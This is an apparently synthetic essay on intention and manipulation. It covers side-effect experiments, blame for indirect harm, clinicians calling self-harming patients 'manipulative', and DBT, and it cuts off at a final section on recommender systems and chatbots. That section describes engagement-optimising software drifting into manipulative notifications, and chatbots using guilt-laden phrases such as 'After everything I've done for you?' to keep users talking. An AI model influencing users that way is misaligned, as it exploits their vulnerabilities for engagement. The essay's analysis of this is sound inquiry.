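More than twice as many people said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally as said that harming it had been his intention. These answers are consistent on Bratman's view that a person can sometimes do something intentionally without intending it. The last two rows are the most encouraging for Dana. When the harm was a means or a goal, agreement with both statements rose sharply and the gap between them almost closed. So people can tell an aim from a known side effect when the story makes the difference clear and the question asks about it.

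Misunderstandings among Dana's friends are more likely to start when they repeat each other's answers. Suppose Ben tells Priya that Dana "did it on purpose", meaning only that she knew what would happen. Priya may think he means that Dana wanted Rob to be lonely, and may add that Dana is vindictive when she passes it on. The group could then come to see a known side effect as Dana's aim without learning anything new about her. Ben could avoid this by saying that Dana knew Rob would be lonely.

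### How far the chairman's case generalises

The original finding is one of the more secure results in experimental philosophy. FORRT's online record of replications, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two, both successful. One is from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories. It found a difference between harm and help of 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original study; psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

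But the finding depends heavily on the story. In the German experiments, which involved 565 people, most readers judged the side effect intentional in the chairman's story but not in the minister's or the sniper's. In an earlier American study, 55% had said that the sniper intentionally alerted the enemy. When Lau and Reisenzein tried nine stories together, most of which earlier researchers had used successfully, the chairman's was the only one in which a majority called the side effect intentional. They had more success in a final experiment with a new story modelled closely on the chairman's.

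Their test was stricter than Knobe's, because in the first three experiments they used only harmful side effects and looked for a majority. There is still an asymmetry if 30% of people think the minister intentionally deprived applicants of places and almost nobody would say he intentionally provided extra ones. The 45 students who read all nine stories also read a second version of each, in which the character wanted the harm. This may have made them more careful about calling the harm intentional in the first version.

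Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, included helpful side effects and still found no asymmetry. The study divided 416 Iranian students among eight harmful and eight helpful stories, 26 to each. Groups of 26 are small, but Knobe had only about 39 readers for each version of the chairman's story, and 26 should be enough to detect a difference as large as his, so the stories, the language or the students' expectations must have mattered.

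The wording of Knobe's story may contribute too. Lymer and Blomberg, in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, argue that the story differs significantly from his abstract summary of it, in which a man merely believes that his plan will have some further effect. In the story, a colleague raises the harm as an objection, with the word "but", and the chairman dismisses it. There is no such conversation in Knowing Dana's case. If Priya had said, "But they'll all drop Rob," and Dana had replied that she didn't care, her case would be much closer to the chairman's.

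How much "I don't care" matters by itself is less clear. Guglielmo and Malle found in four of their studies that people's judgements followed what the character wanted. Lau and Reisenzein had the minister, the sniper and the chairman express regret in some versions and indifference in others, and found no reliable difference in how many people said that they had acted intentionally. More than 80% of readers said that even a regretful chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. This is some evidence against Sripada's view that people infer the chairman's values from what he says, but there were only about 20 readers for each version. Asked instead whether depriving applicants of places had been the minister's intention, people were somewhat more willing to say yes if he was indifferent than if he regretted it.

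McGuire (2014) goes further and argues that the effect is an artefact of hypothetical cases and doesn't show how people ordinarily use the word "intentionally". People who know the chairman personally would have other evidence about him and might want to defend him. Dana's friends have years of evidence about her, and those who like her have a reason to judge her generously.

### Arthur stays at home

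Most of these stories are about executives and soldiers. The one closest to Dana's situation comes from *What Can the Side-Effect Effect Teach Us about How Intentionality Is Attributed* (Papadopoulos, 2024), which examines whether a psychiatric diagnosis changes people's answers. In the story, Arthur doesn't want to go to a birthday party. His brother offers to make an excuse for him, but warns that Arthur's girlfriend, Susanne, won't go without him and will be upset to miss an old school friend. Arthur says he doesn't care about that either way, and stays at home. In the helpful version, Susanne is pleased to have missed an old school rival.

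Half of the 64 psychology students in the first experiment were also told that Arthur feared humiliation in company and had recently been diagnosed with an anxiety disorder. Other stories featured depression, an eating disorder and mania. The students rated how appropriate it would be to say that the character had acted intentionally, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

The harmful versions scored 3.95 without a diagnosis and 3.86 with one, and the helpful versions scored 2.09 and 2.58. The diagnosis made no reliable difference to these ratings or to the ratings of blame. Papadopoulos told 33 other students that the character had a genetic abnormality that affected his behaviour, and told another 32 that people with his disorder often behave this way. The diagnosis still made no reliable difference in either group.

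Papadopoulos then repeated the first experiment with 32 postgraduates who were training as clinical psychologists and had already treated clients. They gave lower ratings of intention than the undergraduates did for every kind of story, including Knobe's. A diagnosis made no reliable difference to their answers either. They may have been more cautious because their training had taught them how many causes behaviour can have. Clinicians may not be as cautious about real patients, who can be frightening or exhausting in a way that Arthur is not.

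Papadopoulos worries that people may treat someone with a psychiatric disorder as less capable than others but just as culpable. The results support this only weakly. The first experiment had 16 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the diagnosis. The students also did not think it particularly appropriate to say that Arthur intentionally upset Susanne. Their rating of 3.95 was slightly below the middle of the scale, though higher than their rating for saying that he intentionally pleased her.

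This should reassure Dana a little. People seem much less ready to call a harm intentional when it is a girlfriend's disappointment rather than pollution. But losing a whole circle of friends is worse than missing a party, so the friends might judge her more harshly than the students judged Arthur.

### What a majority can't settle

Knobe said that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal". If four people in five call the chairman's harm intentional, we learn how they use the word, and perhaps what they expect of chairmen, but not whether he intended the harm in the sense that matters for blame. Anscombe's and Bratman's tests might give a different answer, and a survey of visitors to a Manhattan park would be a poor way to decide which answer is right.

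Experiments can still reveal a mistake when people's answers depend on something they would themselves reject as irrelevant. In a 2017 study, Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde gave similar stories to professional French judges. The judges were also more willing to call a bad side effect intentional than a good one, and their willingness increased with the severity of the harm. Under the English rule in *Woollin*, a jury may treat a harm that the defendant knew to be virtually certain as intended, so a judge who thinks that the chairman acted intentionally isn't necessarily wrong. But the chairman could have been equally certain of the side effect whether it killed one fish or all the fish in a river, so a judge who finds more intention in the second case is treating the amount of damage as evidence of the chairman's state of mind.

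The same check would work on Dana's friends. Suppose they hear that Rob missed one dinner and conclude that she didn't mean any harm, but then hear that he has been miserable for a month. If they now decide that she meant it all along, they should ask what they have learned about her. They may have learned something if she knew how miserable he was and kept talking. If she didn't know, they have a reason to ring him, but they have learned nothing new about what she intended.

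People are better justified in treating harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect, a distinction many philosophers would defend. Cushman and Young (2011) report that several studies have found this distinction in ordinary moral judgements. They add that people whose judgements fit a philosophical principle needn't have reasoned from it. Someone may be sure that pushing a man in front of a trolley is wrong before she can say why. Her confidence is some evidence for the doctrine of double effect, but she might be just as sure because pushing people is violent.

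### Two ways to deny a man a liver

In 2002, Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported that people judge direct harm as worse than indirect harm, even when the result is the same. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (2021), Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated part of this work with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online.

In one of the stories, X controls the waiting list for liver transplants, and Mr Y is first in line. X thinks Mr Y shouldn't have priority because he ruined his liver by drinking, although the rules say this doesn't count. X can break the rules either by lowering Mr Y's score by 20 points or by raising everyone else's by 20. In the other story, a zookeeper can save most of the species in a zoo from a parasite. The keeper can either painlessly poison the animals in which the parasite breeds, which will wipe out five species, or poison the parasites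 with something that will also wipe out five species.

On average, both groups thought the direct option was worse in both stories. The effects ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.70 that Royzman and Baron had found across eight stories. However, the Americans' figures for the transplant story imply that only about 30% thought it worse to lower Mr Y's score, while about 15% thought it worse to raise the others' and about 55% saw no difference.

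The majority seems right about the transplant. In both cases X is trying to keep the liver from Mr Y, and Mr Y loses his place. The difference between the zookeeper's options is more important, because the deaths of the breeding animals are a means of getting rid of the parasite, while the deaths from the other poison are a known side effect. A person can therefore prefer the indirect option at the zoo for a respectable reason that doesn't apply to the hospital. The two stories test different things, although Ziano and colleagues treat both as indirect harm.

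Vengeful Dana could copy X. Instead of criticizing Rob, she could praise everybody else until no places were left on the summer trip. This would be better for Rob because it would do less damage to his reputation. But if she did it to keep him off the trip, she would be aiming at his exclusion just as much, and many people might not notice because she had never criticized him.

### Getting somebody else to do it

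Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, studied harm that depends on another agent's decision, unlike the harm in the cases of X and the zookeeper. In their first experiment, 150 people read about a large pharmaceutical company that owns a cancer drug that makes little profit. Some read that the company raised the price from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Participants rated how unethical the large company's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating was 6.85 when the company raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, even though patients paid more in the second case.

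A third group saw both cases side by side and tended to think that selling the rights was worse. The same reversal happened with 165 people who read about a developer with contaminated land. People who saw only one case judged the developer more harshly when it cleaned up 40% of the contamination and then built houses (7.09) than when it sold the land to another firm that built houses without cleaning up anything (5.80). People who compared the two cases thought selling was worse.

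These comparisons don't show that people judge indirect harm to be worse when they think carefully. The indirect route also led to higher prices or more poison, so people who saw both cases may simply have noticed which outcome was worse. There is also a good reason to be more lenient towards the large drug company, because participants weren't told that the company knew what the buyer would charge.

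In later experiments, Paharia and colleagues found that doubts about what the first company knew or could control did not fully explain why people judged it more leniently. When people reflected on the cases, acting through someone else affected their judgments only to the extent that it suggested less knowledge or control. The remaining leniency seemed to arise because people don't automatically consider the motives of someone who causes harm indirectly.

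Dana's friends may make this mistake when they say that she "only told her side". One remedy is to ask whether they would think the same of her if she had deleted Rob's name from the guest list herself. If that would make them angry, they need to explain why the conversation is different. They might have a good answer, such as that she couldn't have known what they would do, though that would excuse her in the unlucky case but not in the vengeful one.

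Jurors may make a similar mistake about liability. The law often makes an employer pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. According to *Vicarious Windfalls*, jurors can be much less willing to hold the company liable than the employee who directly caused the harm. This may be a reasonable judgment of blame, but it applies the rule poorly because the employer's liability doesn't depend on blame.

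### When the manipulator wanted it

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) points out that intermediaries who carry out someone else's decision cause the outcome directly and know what they are trying to accomplish, though they may not know why. Dana's friends know that they are dropping Rob, but they may not know that Dana wanted them to.

Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw asked in 2015 whether such a hidden wish affects how much people blame the person who acts. In their stories, someone does wrong under pressure from a situation that a third party has created. People blamed the wrongdoer less if the third party had created the situation to make him do it, but only when he did exactly what the third party had intended. They seemed to blame him less because they saw the third party as controlling him. Phillips and Shaw found no sign that people were moving a fixed amount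 of blame from one person to the other, or that they thought the wrongdoer's situation was harder to resist.

Given these findings, people would probably blame the friends less for dropping Rob if they heard the story from vengeful Dana than if they heard it from knowing Dana. If vengeful Dana wanted them to drop him but they smashed his car windows instead, her intention would excuse them much less.

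People are probably wrong to blame Ben less because of Dana's secret wish. Ben has always disliked Rob, and he hears the same words and drops him with relief whether or not Dana wants him to. If his spite doesn't reduce Dana's blame, it is hard to see why her wish should reduce his. A friend who sincerely trusted her has a better excuse, because he didn't know her motive. He would lose that excuse if he had guessed what she wanted and gone along with it, even though she would have been controlling events just as successfully.

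### Leaving the details to someone else

Acting through others can also change what people are willing to do. According to Paharia and colleagues, people in one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments were even more likely to go along with shocking a victim when they could direct somebody else to give the shocks.

Experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025 suggest that people are more likely to cheat through a machine when they don't have to give it explicit instructions. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could make money by lying. When they reported the numbers themselves, about 95% were honest. When a machine reported for them and they had to give it explicit rules, about three quarters were honest. When they only had to choose a goal for it, on a scale from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty.

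Someone who sets the goal to maximum profit never has to tell the machine to report a four as a six. But the numbers on the die are already fixed, so the machine can earn her more only by misreporting them. If she understands this, she is aiming at the false reports as a means to profit, even if she says that she only wanted to earn more and left the method to the machine.

Dana could leave the method to her friends in the same way, by saying, "I just can't face seeing him this summer, but do whatever you think is best." If she would be content for them to run two separate trips, she may really be leaving the decision to them. If the house is already booked and she knows they can only keep Rob away from her by leaving him behind, she has asked them to exclude him without saying so.

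## Clinical studies of self-harm and the label "manipulative"

Psychiatric staff often suspect patients of asking for things indirectly. A patient harms herself, the people around her respond with alarm and care, and a staff member writes in her notes that she is manipulative. The staff have inferred her aim from her effect on others, as Dana's friends would if they concluded from Rob's leaving that she must have wanted him to leave. Researchers have studied this inference more closely in clinics than anywhere else.

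Most of the argument concerns borderline personality disorder. People with this diagnosis have unstable emotions, relationships and self-image, and often act on impulse. One of the official criteria, which Sitton, Du Rocher Schudlich and Byrne quote, is repeated suicidal behaviour, threats or self-harm.

A threat can be sincere whatever effect it has on other people. *Drawing the Line* (Schwan-Rosenwald, 2007) reports that up to 10% of patients with the disorder die by suicide, so staff who dismiss a threat as manipulation may be making a fatal mistake.

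### "Function does not prove intention"

Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for suicidal patients, objected to the label "manipulative" in her 1993 textbook on borderline personality disorder (BPD). After being called manipulative "a bazillion times", Phoenix_Rising (2017) copied out the passage for other members of an Australian mental health forum in *Are People With BPD Manipulative?*.

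Linehan starts from two dictionary definitions that describe manipulators as shrewd, devious or artful. In her experience, patients with the disorder who want to influence someone are usually direct and forceful rather than artful. She accepts that they influence people, especially by threatening suicide or showing extreme distress. But anyone in pain influences the people who respond to it, and we don't say that a man with a broken leg is manipulating the ambulance crew when he groans.

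Linehan's main argument is about learning. In one of her examples (the names are added), Leah threatens suicide whenever her partner, Sam, criticises her, and he then stops criticising and reassures her. His reassurance will probably make her more likely to threaten suicide the next time he criticises her. It may therefore be the function of her threats, in the same sense that the friends' rallying is the function of Dana's story. But as Linehan puts it, "Function does not prove intention", and it doesn't follow that Leah is trying to change how Sam treats her, or that she has noticed the connection.

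One reply is that Leah intends it unconsciously. Linehan thinks that clinicians who say this are reasoning in a circle, and that their inferences about patients' minds are too unreliable to justify a word as damning as "manipulative". She is right if their only evidence is the effect on Sam. But they could have other evidence, as Joan's relatives would if her presents changed with their visits.

Linehan goes too far in saying that only self-report can measure intention. People also show what they intend by what they plan and when they stop trying, which is why Bratman's signs are useful. Linehan says that behaviour like Leah's isn't manipulative in any standard sense. It might be manipulative on Klenk's later definition, if Sam's reassurance keeps Leah's threats going whether or not they show Sam any good reason to give it. But that definition implies very little about blame, and most people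 who read "manipulative" in a patient's notes will take it as an accusation.

The opposite mistake is to treat Linehan's argument as proof that patients never intend these effects. NEABPD Israel, which advises families, describes patients' effect on others as "incidental, not intentional". That may be true of most patients, but it needs separate evidence.

### What patients say

In *Reasons for suicide attempts and nonsuicidal self-injury*, Brown, Comtois and Linehan (2002) asked 75 chronically suicidal women with borderline personality disorder why they had harmed themselves. Almost all said they had wanted relief from negative emotions, whether or not they had meant to die. When they had not meant to die, they more often said they had wanted to express anger, punish themselves, distract themselves or feel normal again.

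The women who had attempted suicide more often said they had wanted to make other people better off. This aim concerns other people, but it is almost the opposite of what staff usually mean by manipulation. Someone who believes, however wrongly, that her family would be happier without her is not trying to get anything out of them.

Studies of wider groups give a similar picture. Taylor, Jomar and colleagues (2018), in *A meta-analysis of the prevalence of different functions of non-suicidal self-injury*, combined 46 studies of people who had injured themselves without meaning to die. They estimated that between 66% and 81% had reasons to do with their own thoughts and feelings, most often to escape from bad ones. Between 33% and 56% had reasons to do with other people. (The percentages can add up to more than 100% because many people gave both kinds of reason.)

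*Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Functions as Pathways to Future Self-Harm Repetition* reports the answers of 528 sixteen-year-olds who had harmed themselves without meaning to die. Of these, 92.4% gave at least one reason to do with their own feelings, and 27.1% gave at least one to do with other people. Just 7.6% gave only reasons to do with other people.

Even those reasons need not be manipulative. In Taylor and colleagues' analysis, the most common one was to communicate distress, for example to show others how desperate the person was, and the least common was to hurt or punish someone. If Leah wants Sam to know how bad she feels, and she really does feel that bad, she is giving him a good reason to pay attention, even though her way of telling him may be dangerous and may frighten him badly.

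A minority of patients do report hostile aims. In *Functions of nonsuicidal self-injurious behavior in Russian patients with suicidal ideation*, 19.4% of the patients gave revenge as a reason, while 96.1% wanted to regulate their feelings. That minority is too large to ignore, but a nurse who assumed that every patient wanted revenge would be wrong about four in five of them.

### What psychiatrists assumed

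In 1979, John Bancroft, Keith Hawton and colleagues compared the reasons patients gave for harming themselves with the reasons clinicians ascribed to them. According to Brown's summary in *The Behavioral Treatment of Self-Mutilation*, clinicians most often thought that patients were making a hostile attempt to influence other people, but the patients usually did not give this reason.

The disagreement doesn't show who was right, since patients may hide a hostile aim or fail to recognise it. But a psychiatrist usually meets the patient after her family has rushed to the hospital. He can see how her self-harm has affected them but has to infer what she felt beforehand, so he is likely to give too much weight to the effect on her family.

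The psychiatrists were probably right that some patients were angry. Brown reports that 38% of patients in two related studies combined said they had been angry beforehand. However, at least 57% had felt lonely or unwanted, and 45% had felt like a failure. A person can also be furious with her husband when she harms herself but not do it to upset him, just as Dana can be furious with Rob but talk to her friends only for comfort.

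Clinicians may also give the diagnosis to patients because they feel manipulated by them, and would then find that patients with the diagnosis make them feel that way. University of Washington Magazine's *UW professor takes new approach to preventing suicide* quotes Shireen Rizvi, a former student of Linehan's, who had seen people get the diagnosis because staff disliked them or found them troublesome.

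This suspicion may come more from work on the wards than from training, since the trainee clinicians in Papadopoulos's experiment were more cautious than undergraduates about calling side effects intentional.

### Asking at the time

In most of these studies, patients explained something they had done weeks or years earlier. In a study published in 2009, Matthew Nock, Mitchell Prinstein and Sonya Sterba tried to collect reports closer to the time of the event. They gave handheld computers to 30 adolescents and young adults who had recently harmed themselves. For two weeks, the participants answered questions when the computer prompted them, and made an entry whenever they thought about harming themselves or did so. They recorded 1,262 episodes of such thoughts and behaviour.

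Participants said they had wanted to get rid of a thought or feeling in about 65% of the episodes in which they injured themselves without meaning to die, to feel something in about 25%, to escape from a task or from other people in about 15%, and to communicate with someone or get attention in about 4%. As in the studies that relied on memory, reasons to do with the person's own feelings were more common than reasons to do with other people, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main explanation for that difference. But communication was the least common reason in the diaries, whereas in Taylor and colleagues' analysis it was the most common reason to do with other people.

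A diary can't remove every problem with self-report. Few people like to admit, even to a computer, that they wanted to punish their mother. The people who denied meaning to damage anyone's reputation with gossip had a similar motive. Patients may be even more reluctant if they have heard a nurse call them attention-seeking.

Taylor and colleagues found that one widely used questionnaire produced higher figures than another for both kinds of reason. Its answers go straight from "not relevant" to "somewhat relevant", so a person who only occasionally has a given reason is more likely to be counted as having it. The other questionnaire offers "rarely" as an answer, which the researchers did not count as giving a reason. They therefore recommend looking at the ranges rather than any single percentage.

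A more basic problem is that people can report only the effects they know about. In a 1991 study that Brown describes, 40% of people who had harmed themselves said they did it to relieve bad feelings, but 69% said they felt relief. At least 29% therefore felt relief without having acted to get it. If the relief made them more likely to harm themselves again, it was a function of the behaviour but not an aim. A partner's reassurance could also make self-harm more likely without being an aim, and then even an honest patient would not report it as a reason.

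Researchers add to the confusion by using "function" for both motives and reinforcers. *Non-suicidal self-injury function*, a study of depressed adolescents, defines functions as "the motives or reinforcers" of self-injury. A patient may be able to report her motives, but she may know nothing about a reinforcer, which is a consequence that makes her more likely to repeat the behaviour. A questionnaire that asks people why they harmed themselves can measure motives, but Linehan's argument is about reinforcers.

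### Changing the response and watching the behaviour

Researchers can test whether other people's reactions maintain a behaviour by changing those reactions and observing whether the behaviour changes. Brian Iwata and colleagues developed such a test for people with developmental disabilities who repeatedly injured themselves, many of whom could not have answered a questionnaire. In 1994 they published the results of 152 of these experiments, called functional analyses, conducted over eleven years.

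Each experiment compares how often one person injures himself under several conditions. A typical set looks like this.

| Condition | What the researcher does | What it suggests if he injures himself most here |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ignores him, but shows concern each time he injures himself | Attention maintains the behaviour |
| Demand | Gives him tasks, but lets him take a short break each time he injures himself | Escape from the tasks maintains it |
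| Alone | Leaves him with nobody to respond, while staff watch from outside | It persists without anyone's reaction, perhaps because of the sensation |
| Play | Gives him toys and friendly attention throughout, and asks nothing of him | Little by itself, because this condition is there for comparison |

A session lasts about fifteen minutes. The researchers run each condition several times, switching between them, so that one unusual session doesn't determine the result. They count the injuries in every session and look for a condition in which the number is consistently higher. If it is higher in the attention sessions, they can test the conclusion by giving the person plenty of attention at other times and none for injuring himself, which should make the behaviour decline.

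Iwata and colleagues ran about 4,000 sessions. Escape from tasks or other unpleasant things maintained the behaviour in 58 of the 152 cases, and attention, food or objects maintained it in 40. In 39 cases, the behaviour persisted without anyone reacting to it. Eight cases showed more than one of these patterns, and the results for the other seven were unclear.

Other people's responses therefore maintained the behaviour in nearly two thirds of these cases. This is a much larger share than the diaries would suggest, but the figures aren't comparable, because the participants were very different and the diaries measured people's reasons for self-injury rather than what maintained it. The cases show that other people's responses can maintain self-injury without any sign that the person is scheming. Suppose a man who can't speak stops injuring himself once his carers give him regular breaks from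 a task he hates. They have learned what he needed and how to help him, but not whether he had a plan.

Nobody could ethically run the same experiment on Leah, because it would mean reassuring her after some suicide threats and ignoring others to see which response led to more threats. For patients like her, the evidence about the function of the behaviour comes from interviews and from what happens when treatment changes how other people respond, so it is weaker than Iwata's.

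### What staff mean by the word

Some of the dispute is about the word itself. Len Bowers, who studied psychiatric nursing, observed in 2003 that "manipulation" came up so often in talk about these patients that one might wrongly think it was the main feature of their disorder. It isn't one of the diagnostic criteria. The psychiatrist Giovanni Stanghellini notes that the behaviours people call manipulation include bullying, lying, physical violence, forming special relationships and setting people against each other, so a nurse who reads "manipulative" in a patient's notes can't tell which of these to expect.

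The philosopher Nancy Potter tried to make the term "manipulative" more precise in *What is manipulative behavior, anyway?* (2006). She says that carers routinely see patients with borderline personality disorder as manipulative and therefore have less empathy for them. She adds that people outside clinics don't use the word for similar behaviour. A man who tells his girlfriend that he couldn't live without her may sound romantic, but if a patient says the same to her boyfriend at visiting time, staff may record it as manipulative.

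Potter accepts that some patients are manipulative, but she objects that clinicians mix the judgement that a patient's behaviour is a symptom with the judgement that it is morally wrong. A patient who lies to get a nurse into trouble may be doing something wrong that has nothing to do with her disorder. Another may threaten suicide so often that her friends stop answering the phone, and this is a serious problem for her even if she has done nothing wrong.

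In a later book, Potter proposed a working definition. As Stanghellini summarises it, a manipulative person dramatises her needs or feelings in a way designed to work on someone's vulnerability and get a response indirectly, and the other person feels trapped. The words "designed to" make intention part of the definition. A nurse may feel trapped because she is alone on a night shift with twenty patients, so she can infer very little from that feeling about what any one of them intended.

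Stanghellini describes a woman in her forties on a surgical ward who refused her medication, attacked a nurse and demanded special treatment. Staff attributed her behaviour to egoism, sadism or a wish to control them. When he interviewed her, she said that nobody had explained what they were doing to her and that she had been worried. Attacking a nurse is still wrong, but her account explains why she was difficult without a theory of her personality.

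His more ambitious theory is that some patients "manipulate" people to find out about them, much as a child handles an object to learn what it is. One of his patients sat in silence or answered provocatively, and later told him that she had been testing whether he really cared. The theory seems plausible in her case. She still provoked him on purpose, but she wanted to learn something about him and may not have wanted to make him do anything in particular.

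### Patients who do aim at other people

Some patients would not welcome Linehan's defence. Phoenix_Rising, who agreed with her, was intrigued that several other forum members with the diagnosis called themselves manipulative. They may have picked up the word from staff. But if we tell them that they can't have been manipulative because people like them only express pain, we overrule their account of themselves, as the psychiatrists did to patients in Bancroft and Hawton's study.

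The psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg gives aggression a much larger role in the disorder than Linehan does. Schwan-Rosenwald thinks Kernberg's account explains a great deal of patients' behaviour and that Linehan fails to address aggression at all. That criticism has some merit, because a therapist who can hear only pain in what Leah says won't be much use to her on days when she wants to hurt Sam.

Denying every such aim can also be condescending. If Leah's threats happen to her, as a seizure would, Sam has no reason to ask her to stop and she has no reason to think she could. She may also want reasonable things from him, such as an evening without criticism. People who treat her threats as meaningless outbursts or as blackmail will never find that out.

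It is hard to tell from outside whether Leah aims at Sam's reaction, and the signs that worked for Dana work less well here. Suppose Leah threatens suicide when Sam packs a bag and calms down when he agrees to stay. We would expect this if she were using the threat to keep him, but also if his leaving made her despair, because the despair would lift when he agreed to stay. Vengeful Dana and knowing Dana want different things and will eventually behave differently, whereas a desperate Leah and a calculating Leah both want Sam to stay, and she may be both at once.

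More specific evidence could help show what Leah intended. If she told a friend beforehand that she would frighten Sam into staying, that was her aim. But having that aim wouldn't prove that she was safe, since people who make threats to influence others can also intend to carry them out.

### Responsibility without blame

Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked as a therapist with people with personality disorders, thinks that good clinicians avoid both blaming patients and excusing them. They hold patients responsible for harming themselves or others, because treatment asks patients to change what they do and would make no sense if they had no control over it. But clinicians who blame their patients tend to make them feel worthless, which makes them more likely to give up on treatment or harm themselves again.

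Pickard's solution is to separate responsibility from blame. On her account, people are responsible for their behaviour if they know what they are doing and have enough control to do otherwise. Knowledge and control come in degrees, and a patient in a crisis may have much less control than on an ordinary day. Whether anyone should blame the patient is a further question. Pickard also distinguishes detached blame, which is the cool judgement that someone is at fault, from affective blame, which is the anger, contempt or resentment that people often feel entitled to direct at that person. Affective blame is the kind that clinicians mainly need to avoid.

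A clinician following this advice could ask Leah why she threatened suicide, tell her how it affected Sam, and agree with her on what she will do next time. The clinician can do this without being angry with her or pretending that she couldn't help it. Pickard thinks it helps to know a patient's history, because many people with these disorders grew up with abuse or neglect, and it is hard to despise someone while remembering what she went through as a child.

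Strawson thought of resentment as part of treating someone as a fellow adult, which suggests an objection. On that view, a therapist who never resents anything may be managing her patients instead of taking them seriously. But she can take Leah seriously without resenting her, by expecting an honest answer and holding her to what she agreed. Good teachers do this with pupils every day without needing to get angry.

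The approach is harder to ask of Sam than of a therapist, who has training and colleagues and goes home at the end of the day. Sam may have spent three years afraid to leave the house, and he may reasonably be angry whether or not Leah meant to frighten him. He can still accept Pickard's point that his anger is a poor guide to what Leah intended and an even worse way to get her to stop.

DBT asks therapists to combine much the same attitudes. Forsythe Cox's *The most important thing to remember about assumptions* lists among DBT's working assumptions that patients are doing the best they can, and that they need to do better and try harder. Both can be true, just as a learner driver can be doing her best and still need to drive better before anyone lets her on a motorway. As the title implies, therapists adopt these assumptions because they are useful, so the assumptions are not evidence about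 what any particular patient intended.

### Treatment that doesn't depend on the answer

A DBT therapist tries to find out what maintains self-harm without first deciding whether the patient is manipulative. Brown describes how therapist and patient go through a single episode in detail, covering what happened beforehand, what she thought and felt, what she did, and what followed. If self-harm relieved a feeling, they work on other ways to bear or reduce it. If someone became kinder to her, they look at how she could get that kindness without harming herself.

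Brown warns that therapists who see patients as fragile often respond to self-harm with more comfort or extra sessions, which can strengthen the behaviour. Many patients have learned that self-harm is one of the few things that reliably makes people listen. He recommends giving patients plenty of warmth and attention before they reach that point, so that they don't have to be in danger to get them.

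The same thinking lies behind DBT's "24-hour rule". Therapists encourage patients in crisis to ring them for help before harming themselves. If a patient has already harmed herself, her therapist gives no supportive phone calls for the next 24 hours and deals only with her basic medical needs. NEABPD Israel says the rule leaves some therapists aghast.

The rule may feel to a patient who has just hurt herself like a punishment for attention-seeking, the accusation Linehan wanted to get rid of. It helps if the therapist explains the rule to every patient at the start, before anyone has done anything to be accused of. She can truthfully say that attention influences everybody's behaviour, including her own, and that she wants the patient to get more of it by ringing early. The rule makes most sense for patients whose self-harm depends on other people's responses. If a patient harms herself alone,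 tells no one and feels calmer, the therapist's attention afterwards may have little to do with why she does it.

Trials show that the treatment as a whole helps. In the first, which Brown summarises, Linehan and colleagues assigned 47 women with the disorder to a year of DBT or the usual treatment in their community. Fewer of the women in DBT harmed themselves during the year, and those who did harmed themselves less often and less severely. The DBT group also spent less time in hospital but was no less depressed. Schwan-Rosenwald quotes Linehan's assessment that they "acted better but were still miserable". In a later trial, DBT halved the rate of suicide attempts compared with treatment by experts who did not use behavioural methods.

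These results can't show which part of the treatment made the difference. To investigate this, Linehan, Korslund and colleagues (2015), in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk*, randomly assigned 99 women to the full treatment or to one of two versions that left out either individual therapy or training in skills such as tolerating distress. Suicide attempts fell by similar amounts in all three groups. Self-injury without suicidal intent fell more in the two groups that had skills training, which suggests that many patients needed something else to do when their feelings became unbearable. The trial did not test the 24-hour rule separately, so DBT might work as well without it.

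Sam could change his own responses without accusing Leah of anything. He could be affectionate on days when nothing has gone wrong, and raise complaints without making her fear that he is about to leave. He could also promise to listen whenever she says she feels desperate, even if she hasn't made a threat. If she does threaten suicide, he should still get help at once, because she might die if he ignores her to see whether she means it.

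## Recommender systems and chatbots whose influence no person intended

A therapist has to work out, one episode at a time, what keeps Leah threatening suicide. Software engineers have an advantage because they decide what to reward their software for, but they often don't know how it will earn the reward. Philosophers of manipulation have therefore become interested in chatbots and in recommender systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. Such software can come to influence people in ways that nobody chose, because those ways earn the reward.

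### How software settles on a tactic

Suppose a company wants people to open its video app more often. Its software tests three notifications, each on 10,000 users. Of the people who get "New videos today", 4% open the app, compared with 5% for "Your friends are watching this" and 8% for "Last chance before it's gone". The software drops the first two, tries variations on the third, and keeps the best of those. After a few hundred rounds it may be sending alarming messages to anxious people at midnight, although people at the company chose only which number to increase.

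The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an algorithm like this could settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. In a hypothetical example from Cardiff University, an Instagram engineer wants to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, and the engineer's algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The engineer doesn't foresee the result, which is that the algorithm shows far-right videos calling for insurrection alongside advertisements for guns. This happens because both people who like the videos and people who are appalled by them keep watching.

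Recommender systems on real platforms may have learned to promote angry posts and clickbait. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that companies have had to demote such posts. They accept that this is weak evidence, since the posts may also spread because of how social networks work or what people want to read.

They are more worried about systems that maximise engagement over a long period. Software that maximises only the next click can pick a sensational headline, but it can't get anyone addicted in one step. Software that maximises viewing over several months could do it gradually, and researchers would find this harder to detect. Yet platforms became interested in long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait.

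Chatbots can also learn manipulative phrases by imitation, because the novels and conversations in their training data contain many of them. A chatbot that replies "After everything I've done for you?" may be repeating a pattern that nobody has rewarded it for. In that case, keeping the user talking is an effect of the phrase but not its function. It becomes the function if later training makes the phrase more common because the phrase keeps people talking.

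### Is it manipulation?

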